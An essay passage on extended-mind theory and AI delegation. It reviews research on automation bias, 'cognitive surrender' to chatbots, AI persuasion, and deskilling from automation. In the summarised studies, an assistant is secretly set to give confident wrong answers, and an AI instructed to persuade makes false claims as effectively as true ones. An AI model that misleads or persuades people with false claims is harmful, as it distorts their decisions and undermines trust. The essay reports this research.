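Clark has since applied the theory to AI. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he expects people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized A.I.". His paper *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that building hybrid thinking systems, part biological and part not, is basic human nature. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission far more worried about AI than he is, reports that Clark also asks for "extended cognitive hygiene", or critically evaluating what one lets into one's mind. That advice seems to conflict with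 automatic acceptance. The two are compatible if people examine a tool carefully before adopting it and trust it afterwards, as they do with a watch. But a watch that has kept good time will probably continue to, while a chatbot can be excellent on one question and wrong on the next, in the same confident tone.

### Extending a skill or handing it over

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) gives a more exact account of when AI extends a person and when it replaces her. It defines a cognitive extender as something outside the body that is coupled to a person and improves her thinking, "such that all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when it is gone. In the paper's notation, $A[E]$ is a person $A$ extended by a tool $E$, $A + E$ is two separate parties collaborating, and $A \leftarrow E$ is the tool replacing the person. $A_E$ is a person who has learned the tool's method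 and no longer needs it.

Translation can take any of these forms. Someone who has a program translate a whole novel has handed the job over. Someone who studies the result and picks up its turns of phrase has learned from it. Extension is when a regular user who knows a little of both languages works through the text with the program, as she may do, and corrects sentences that make no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect her to do much better than she or the program could alone. That is possible, but it wasn't the usual result in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

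Their definition also separates dependence from decline. Write $P(A)$ for a person's performance before she had the tool, and $P(A[\varnothing])$ for her performance after somebody takes it away. The gain from having the tool and the loss from removing it are

$$G = P(A[E]) - P(A), \qquad L = P(A[E]) - P(A[\varnothing])$$

Suppose a translator scored 60 before she had the program and scores 85 with it. If she falls back to 60 without it, her loss equals her gain ($L = G$), and the program has extended her abilities without weakening them. If she falls to 50, then $L > G$, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call atrophy. If she falls only to 70, she has learned something from the program. She scores 85 at work in all three cases, so an employer who looks only at finished translations can't tell which one applies. *Artificial intelligence and human enhancement* raises the possibility of AI letting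 people behave as if they were naturally more intelligent, and that description also fits all three cases.

If a doctor and a diagnostic program form one extended person, the doctor plausibly remains legally responsible for the diagnosis and the developer is less to blame. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that companies could then use extended humans, whom they call extended "zombies", wherever the law forbids autonomous systems or requires a human supervisor. The judge who signs every recommendation unread would be one, and calling the machine part of her mind would make this practice look respectable without improving it.

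### Coupled to a mind, or part of it

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the theory rests on a mistake. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer for Clark that it was coupled to the mathematician. Nerve cells are coupled to the muscles they control without being part of them, so close coupling alone can't make a notebook part of Otto's mind. Whether the notebook is part of his mind depends on its own nature, and settling that requires an account of what distinguishes thinking from everything else.

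They propose two marks of thinking. First, it involves representations whose meaning doesn't depend on convention, whereas the words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because English speakers have agreed on it. Second, it involves particular kinds of causal process, which on present evidence occur in brains but not in systems that combine brains with tools.

The blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) reproduces a passage in which Clark finds it nearly unintelligible to ask whether a pencil is cognitive by itself. One could ask the same of a single neuron, he argues, but the whole system does the thinking. He also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back when needed. Everyone would count that store as part of the Martian's mind, even though the words get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa don't insist that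 every part of a thought must have meaning of its own. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, argues that this concession allows Otto's case to count as extended cognition, since his brain supplies whatever meaning the process needs that isn't borrowed from convention. She adds that coupling is how one ought to find the boundaries of a thinking system, so reasoning from coupling is the theory's central claim rather than a mistake.

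Piredda seems right that Adams and Aizawa haven't shown that anyone committed a fallacy. But if coupling is the criterion, its supporters have to defend it, and people who don't already find the Otto example convincing have little reason to adopt it.

Adams and Aizawa supported the argument about causal processes by pointing out that consumer electronics can't process language or recognise faces in varied conditions, as a brain can. AI software now does both, perhaps by quite different means, which weakens their evidence but doesn't help Clark very much. A system that can compose an argument without being prompted by its user's notes looks less like a notebook and more like a second thinker, so the right description may be $A + E$ after all.

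Despite its length, the dispute has limited bearing on delegation. Both sides agree that Otto needs the notebook to find the museum. Their practical disagreement is about what other people may do to the notebook.

### A part of the mind that somebody else owns

Clark and Chalmers wonder whether Otto would believe what he read if somebody had tampered with his notebook, and they leave the question open. Chatbot users face that question regularly, because the company that runs a chatbot, unlike the maker of a notebook, can change it at any time. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who had grown used to the older model lost access to it overnight. The company restored it for paying subscribers after users protested.

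Defenders of the theory can reply that brains also change without permission, through illness or drink, and that nobody understands how their own memory works. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that people don't need to know how a keyboard works to use it well. This answers the complaint about opacity for tools whose failures are easy to see, such as a keyboard that types the wrong letter, but a chatbot's false statements look just like its true ones.

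Ownership is a harder problem, because an extender, unlike a brain, can belong to a company with its own interests. Hernández-Orallo and Vold acknowledge that an extender that models its user closely enough to help her can also be used to manipulate her. They suggest that companies may have a commercial reason to let users become more dependent than the benefit justifies. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) examines drawing and writing with generative AI, which it places somewhere between intention and extension. A program that suggests the rest of a sentence helps form what the writer means to say. The paper also examines risks, including creative atrophy and unequal power over what gets generated. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services go down.

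None of this refutes the theory of the extended mind. It may even make the theory more useful to critics of the companies, since under the theory a firm that quietly alters a tool is interfering with its customers' thinking. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* draws that kind of lesson, asking how policy should treat large technology firms if minds depend on what surrounds them. But the theory can't assure users that a tool they rent will serve their own ends, even if it is part of their minds.

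### Whether removing the tool is a fair test

Clark and Chalmers say that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. If the notebook is part of Otto, stealing it is closer to assault than theft. Defenders of AI can use this argument against experiments that measure lost skill. On this view, a researcher who takes away someone's chatbot and finds that she thinks less well has measured an injury that the experiment caused. Similarly, nobody tests a surgeon's competence by taking away her glasses. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask whether a college exam should assess students with their tools ($A[E]$) or without them ($A[\varnothing]$), and suggest that removing deeply integrated tools may become unethical.

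The argument counts against some uses of such tests. An exam should measure the skills a qualification is meant to certify, so if accountants will always have spreadsheets, testing them on long division is pointless. The argument also gives people like Otto a strong claim to keep their aids.

The unaided score is still useful because it shows what a person can do if the service fails or gives her bad advice, and a volunteer who agrees to work without a chatbot for an hour suffers no injury. Clark and Chalmers grant that the brain and body form a portable package that is of interest in its own right. For a reviewer whose job is to catch the machine's errors, the unaided score is the relevant one, because a check is weak if it depends on the thing being checked. A drop in score when the tool is removed proves little by itself, since every extender produces one by definition. Evidence of harm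 requires comparing $P(A[\varnothing])$ with $P(A)$.

### Writing and the warning of Thamus

People who are relaxed about AI often argue that critics said earlier tools would ruin the mind, and the mind survived. The oldest example is in Plato's *Phaedrus*. Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as a drug for memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that it will make people forgetful, because they will stop practising their memory and rely on marks outside themselves. Writing will remind them of things but not teach them, and they will seem wise while knowing little. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions and only repeats itself.

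Thamus was partly right. In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Albert Lord described Yugoslav poets who composed epics of thousands of lines as they sang. He argued that singers lost this ability once they came to think of a song as a fixed text. A real skill faded, and almost nobody misses it. But the people who could judge what a lost skill was worth tend to disappear along with it, which is a reason for caution about the historical argument in general.

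Writing also let people compare accounts side by side, follow proofs too long to remember, and correct one another across centuries. It is less clear whether it made individuals better thinkers. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested this in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) among the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom learned a local script at home without going to school. These readers did little better than non-readers on general tests of memory and reasoning, but they did better on tasks that resembled their use of the script, such as giving clear instructions to someone who wasn't there, as a letter-writer must. Much of writing's benefit to judgement probably came through schools, archives and printed arguments rather than from literacy alone.

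### Calculators, search engines and ageing minds

The evidence on calculators is better, because researchers tested pupils without them. Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, pooled 79 reports. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved them. The exception was the fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 later studies and found gains when calculators were part of both teaching and testing, and no harm to pupils' skills when tests excluded them. So calculators didn't generally cause atrophy, at least in classrooms that kept teaching arithmetic. Timing may explain the fourth-grade result, since children of that age are still learning the skill that the calculator replaces.

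Search engines prompted a famous scare about memory. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner had people type out trivia statements. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would be erased. The second group remembered more. In another experiment, people recalled which folder held a statement better than the statement itself. In a third, people took longer to name the colour of computer-related words after hard questions, which seemed to show that such questions make people think of computers.

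Camerer and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate the colour-naming experiment in a large project on the reliability of social science. The memory result has held up better, although Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well only when they had reason to think that the saving was reliable. That looks more like a sensible way to save effort than damage to memory. Storm and Stone (2015) found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second one better. These experiments show people not bothering to memorise what they expect to find again, and none shows that anybody's memory got worse in general.

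*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of more than 411,000 adults with an average age of about 69. People who used computers, smartphones or the Internet had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment (an odds ratio of 0.42). In studies that followed people over time, users' risk of decline was about 26 per cent lower. The association remained after the researchers allowed for education, income and health.

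This counts against the idea that everyday digital tools cause dementia. It is weaker evidence that they protect anyone, because people whose thinking is starting to decline may give up their devices first, and following people for several years only partly solves this problem. The studies also measured memory and general mental functioning, not judgement, and nearly all of the technology use came before chatbots. If technology does help, one reason may be that older people have to keep learning new devices and programs. A chatbot that takes requests in plain English requires less of this learning.

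### Whether open-ended reasoning is different

The usual reply to these precedents is that AI takes over a different kind of work. *Cognitive Debt* contrasts calculators, which take over arithmetic, with language models, which take on open-ended reasoning, writing and analysis. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* likewise points out that earlier tools mostly retrieved or processed information, while current systems explain, reason and support decisions.

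The reply holds for calculators, because a pupil using one still has to work out that a problem calls for division, and so keeps practising most of what makes arithmetic useful. A chatbot, however, will read the problem, choose the method, and explain what the answer means. In the bail decision, older tools took over gathering facts and some of the predicting, but a chatbot can offer to do the framing and weighing too. The calculator studies can't show what happens to a skill when people stop practising all of its parts.

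People have always handed open-ended reasoning to other people, but a chatbot is a cheap adviser, available at any time for even the smallest question. It can also answer back, which removes Socrates's complaint that written texts cannot respond to questions. However, it makes Thamus's complaint that writing gives people only the appearance of wisdom much more pressing. A user can ask a chatbot for the best case against its own advice, or she can paste the advice into an email without questioning it.

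Research on students suggests that this choice matters. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes an unsettled literature, in which some studies find shallower thinking and others find small to medium benefits when the exchange involves feedback and comparing options. Trials of AI tutors are also relevant, but the longest record of people learning open-ended judgement from machines comes from board games.

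### What Go and chess players learned

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go had seemed to depend on human judgement, because players have no formula for a good move and describe positions in terms of shape and influence. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen.

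The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody on record had made in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better play. *Cognitive Debt* reports that Clark cites this pattern as a sign that players explored neglected parts of the game and weren't merely copying.

In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 750,000 moves by professional Go players from around the time a strong Go program became publicly available. Players made fewer and smaller errors, and younger players improved most. Some copying took place, as players' moves came to match the program's suggestions more often, and play improved most in the opening, where players can memorise its recommended moves. Playing a memorised opening doesn't require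 judgement in the sense of weighing reasons, so judgement probably improved less than move quality.

The chess evidence deals with copying more directly, though on a tiny scale. AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns, or concepts, that distinguished the lines it chose from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

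All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. The final puzzles were new, so the four couldn't have succeeded by remembering answers. But each round had only a dozen or so puzzles and there was no comparison group, so the smallest gain could easily be luck, and some of the rest could come from warming up. A team of researchers also had to get the concepts out of the machine in a form that people could study.

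These are still the best cases of people judging better because of a machine, and they count against the claim that people's skill at open-ended tasks is bound to decay once software does them better. But the players learned in unusual conditions. Tournament rules ban computers during play, so a professional who studies with a program has to make her own decisions against an opponent who will exploit her mistakes within hours.

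A bail judge could borrow part of this routine by writing down her own estimate before she looks at the risk score. But she would wait months to find out whether she was right, and would find out only for the defendants she released. The score would also be a weaker guide for her than AlphaZero is for a grandmaster, since it beats most judges by a modest margin, while AlphaZero would beat a grandmaster in almost every game they didn't draw.

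## How people come to accept machine answers without checking them

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually just acts on the answer, unlike professional Go players, who study with a program but then have to play without it. Suppose a landlord writes to a tenant that he is keeping her deposit to pay for repainting. She asks a chatbot because it is quicker than looking up the law, and within seconds she has four tidy paragraphs explaining that he is entitled to the money. She now feels fairly sure, though all she has learned about the law is what the chatbot told her. She then either compares the answer with her tenancy agreement or gives up the deposit.

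The tenant could have used her own judgement when she decided to ask, when she read the reply, when she noticed how sure she felt, and when she chose whether to check. Psychologists have run experiments on each of these moments, and the oldest experiments come from aviation.

### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in pilots on simulated flights in modern cockpits. A pilot makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error when she acts on a wrong prompt. Some pilots later falsely remembered seeing expected signals that never appeared. In a related experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of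 them an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the students who had only the flight instruments responded far more reliably than those with the aid.

Doctors make both kinds of error too. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, while incorrect or missing alerts raised them by 86.6 per cent. In another experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced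 ones.

These figures show how people respond to bad advice, not how often it harms patients, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of the 5,264, so the pathologists seldom saw a bad suggestion.

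Some of the tendency to accept answers unchecked may have little to do with machines. Gaube and colleagues gave people human-written advice and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made people less accurate whichever label it carried. Chatbots could make the problem worse because they write so well. Freire and colleagues warn that people can mistake fluent and socially apt wording for accuracy or expertise. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias.

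### An assistant that was secretly wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on chatbots. Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, and collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 people. Each person tackled seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. The most famous such problem asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The right answer is five cents, but most people think of ten.

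People could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, shown beside each problem, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory, about a third of whom had no assistant. The others opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the assistant got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. Those who had it got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, a gain of about 25 points and a loss of about 14. (The paper's abstract puts the loss at 15, which is the figure in the third experiment.)

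People with the assistant were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident. When Shaw and Nave later asked for a rating after every problem, confidence was about the same whether the assistant had been right or wrong. People were still more often right on the problems where they felt more confident.

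Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2 per cent of the time. They rejected its answer and got the problem right 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1 per cent of the time.

The 73 per cent figure probably overstates how much judgement people gave up. The assistant's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people without an assistant got more than half of the problems wrong, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure from research on automation bias, which counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then changes to the system's wrong answer. Shaw and Nave didn't record first answers, but their figures allow a rough estimate.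 People opened the chat on 52.8 per cent of the problems where it was set to be wrong. If the chat had no effect when they left it closed, the loss of 14.3 points works out at about 27 lost correct answers for every 100 consultations, which is still a large number. The stricter measure also can't distinguish a person who copied the answer from one who thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

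### Pressure, pay and the people who resisted

Shaw and Nave expected a time limit to make people rely on the assistant more. In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each problem. Their accuracy without the assistant was 32.6 per cent, against 46.9 per cent for people with unlimited time. But they opened the chat slightly less often, and the time limit had no clear effect on how well they told the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. In the combined data from all three experiments, however, people followed wrong advice more often under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the earlier research on time pressure and automation bias as similarly unsettled.

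Under time pressure, people who used the assistant at least twice got 71.3 per cent right when it was correct, far better than people with unlimited time and no help, but 12.1 per cent right when it was wrong.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether surrender could be reduced. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. So they became more selective rather than more distrustful overall, but they still followed most of the wrong answers. Because pay and feedback always came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

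In the time-pressure experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the assistant once or never, and their accuracy didn't depend on whether it was right. They trusted AI less than the regular users did and enjoyed hard thinking a little more, but they scored no higher on a short intelligence test. Intelligence seemed to matter more among people who did consult the assistant. Across the three experiments, people with higher test scores and a greater taste for hard thinking were more likely to correct a wrong answer, while people who trusted AI more were much less likely to.

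These results come from single sessions with one type of puzzle. Participants also had little reason to suspect that the researchers had sabotaged the assistant, and someone whose chatbot has usually been right can reasonably expect it to be right again.

### Losing the words "I don't know"

People had to answer the puzzles, but outside a laboratory they can often decline. The tenant could admit that she doesn't know who is entitled to the deposit and ask a housing charity. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know.

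Researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In most of the experiments, they showed participants answers the model had produced earlier, so that every request got a reply.

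In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. But across the unpaid conditions, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2 per cent correctly. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some correct ones, as well as being used where people would otherwise have declined. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

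Three of the experiments also paid some people ten cents for a right answer, took away ten cents for a wrong one, and paid nothing for declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that this would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken the effect. Payment increased declining slightly in some cases, but AI didn't weaken its effect. With a reminder of the payments before every question, people declined 41 per cent of the time without AI and 8 per cent with it. People without AI answered 27 per cent of questions correctly and lost about half a cent per question, while those with AI answered 16 per cent correctly and lost about six cents. The results were much the same when the advice appeared unrequested, as AI summaries now do in search engines.

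The participants arguably no longer needed to write "I don't know", since the AI had just given them an answer. People usually repeat what a well-informed friend tells them about a film. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to this AI can't have been sensible delegation because it was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. The experiments show that a plausible answer removes people's doubt even when the answer is wrong, and that people rarely notice the error on questions they can't check from memory. Nobody has yet tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. Several newer models answered most of these questions correctly, though all of those tested failed on the hardest one.

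### Arguing with a better debater

Disputing the chatbot's answer is a poor way for the tenant to test it if the chatbot can win the argument even when it is wrong. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

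In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 8.2 points more than randomly recruited members of the public did.

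Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them, and showed them what it would have written in their place. This didn't make the debaters significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

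The machine's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it can make. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

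The AI affected what people did as well as what they said they believed. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Someone persuaded by an argument hasn't necessarily surrendered her judgement, since she may have weighed the reasons. But nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, the length of a typical conversation. The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who rated their opinions again five to ten months later. When people from the donation experiment made a new decision about giving about four and a half months afterwards, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it. These systems were also instructed to persuade, which an ordinary chatbot answering a question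 about a deposit presumably isn't.

### When surrender pays

Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their results support this. In the second experiment, people without a time limit answered 46.9 per cent of problems correctly without the assistant and 51.9 per cent with it, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time.

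Suppose that an AI raises accuracy by $g$ points when it is right, lowers it by $l$ points when it is wrong, and is right in a share $p$ of cases. The change in average accuracy is

$$pg - (1-p)\,l$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

With a gain of 25 points when the AI is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong, it has to be right in more than 15/40, or 37.5 per cent, of cases for people to benefit overall. The unrounded figures from the first experiment give 36 per cent. Both figures assume that the gain and the loss stay the same however often the AI errs, which Shaw and Nave didn't test. People with a more reliable assistant might well check it less, so each error would cause a larger loss.

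The threshold also depends on how well people do without help. The third experiment's figures show this, but they are rough because each person answered only one problem without the assistant.

| Experiment | Right without AI | Right when AI is right | Right when AI is wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
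| Third, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who tried harder needed a better assistant because they had less to gain from it and more to lose. The same calculation for the prescribing experiment gives a threshold of about 60 per cent. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time would be well above all these thresholds.

A tenant who copied every answer from such an AI would probably be right more often than if she had worked alone. Her results could also be identical to those of a neighbour who weighed each answer and agreed with it. So a researcher can't tell from accuracy alone whether anybody exercised judgement, and has to look at what people do when the machine is wrong or ask them for their reasons. Mistakes don't prove that someone failed to think either, because careful people can weigh good reasons and still reach a false conclusion.

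### Calibrated reliance

People show calibrated reliance when they follow a source where it is likely to be right and reject it where it is likely to be wrong. One simple measure of this is the share of right answers they follow minus the share of wrong answers they follow. Someone who follows every answer, or none, scores zero. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the difference was 7.5 points for people who received neither pay nor feedback and 34.5 points for people who received both.

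Ignoring good advice is also a problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only the usual resources scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have left much of its help unused. Results have since improved. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but still didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

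Having the machine explain itself has helped less than hoped, including in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on didn't remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. A link to the exact clause in the housing law would probably help the tenant more than further explanation.

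Holding people responsible for the result has reduced automation bias in some studies but not others. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel responsible. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for accuracy did reduce automation bias, and an experiment in which people did better after learning about the bias and being urged to verify the system. Two people deciding as a crew were misled as easily as one person.

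Feedback has the best support in the chatbot experiments, but people rarely get it in ordinary life. A tenant who gives up her deposit may never learn that she was entitled to it. People are also poor at noticing when they have given up their own judgement. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, nearly all the participants were confident programmers who said in surveys that AI had helped them reach their goals or save time. They described giving up their judgement to it only in group discussions.

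Knowledge of the subject also helps, but it doesn't always prevent mistakes. The very experienced radiologists, who had learned to read mammograms before anyone offered them suggestions, still got 45.5 per cent of them right when the suggestion was wrong, more than twice the beginners' share.

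## How skill fades, or never forms, when a machine does the work

If software flags most tumours, experienced radiologists will get less practice at finding them unaided, and trainees may never get enough.

### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the routine work, because the situations the machine can't handle tend to be ones nobody planned for. Operators therefore need at least as much skill as before, but they have fewer chances to maintain it because the machine now does the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

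Suppose a court let software settle 19 out of 20 bail cases and sent the judge only the unusual ones. An experienced judge could compare an unusual defendant with the thousands of ordinary ones she remembers, but her successor would have seen few ordinary defendants.

Aviation has a long record of this. In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots who relied on automation kept most of their ability to handle the controls. What suffered, as Margondai and colleagues summarise the research, was keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Those are the parts of flying closest to judgement. Long experience doesn't fully protect anyone either. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a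 manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. (Keen pilots may both practise more and fly better, so practice needn't explain all of this.)

Office workers can lose skills in the same way. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

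Machines can also reduce trainees' chances to learn by doing. Robotic surgery let the expert surgeon control the whole operation from a console, so trainees had less to do, and some had to find other ways to learn.

### A simple model of practice

A small model, with invented numbers, shows how the two kinds of loss are related. Let $s_t$ be a person's skill in period $t$, where 1 is the skill of someone in full practice, and let $u$ be the share of the work she does unaided. She loses a fraction $d$ of her skill each period and gains $g$ from a full period of practice:

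$$s_{t+1} = (1-d)\,s_t + g\,u$$

Her skill stops changing when the loss equals the gain, which happens at $s = gu/d$. If $d$ and $g$ are both 0.05, full practice keeps her skill at 1. If she does one-fifth of the work unaided, her skill drifts towards 0.2, and if she does none of it, she loses half her skill in about 13.5 periods.

| Worker | After 10 periods | After 20 | After 50 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
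| Expert, no practice | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Expert, one-fifth practice | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Beginner, one-fifth practice | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Beginner, full practice | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

With one-fifth practice, the expert and the beginner eventually reach the same skill level, the expert through deskilling and the beginner through never-skilling. But the expert declines slowly. After 20 periods she still has nearly four times the beginner's skill, so an employer who sees senior staff coping during an outage could easily conclude that the tool does no harm.

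Real skills don't fade at a constant rate, and people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The model also treats every case as equally instructive, although one hard case may teach more than fifty easy ones. Its most doubtful assumption is that people learn nothing from the work they do with the machine. An assistant that gives good feedback could raise $g$. If $g$ doubled to 0.10, doing half the work unaided would be enough to hold skill at 1.

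### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan use similar accounting for organisations that employ people to catch errors alongside an automated checker. Human capacity in the next period is what remains of present capacity plus what new practice and training add. In their model, the organisation also chooses how much practice to pay for. When the checker improves, each extra unit of human skill prevents fewer errors, so an organisation minimising its total costs invests less in that skill. The managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so the loss is not due to complacency.

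Gan and Gan simulated organisations with three checkers of different quality. Each checker worked for a long time and then failed.

| Checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

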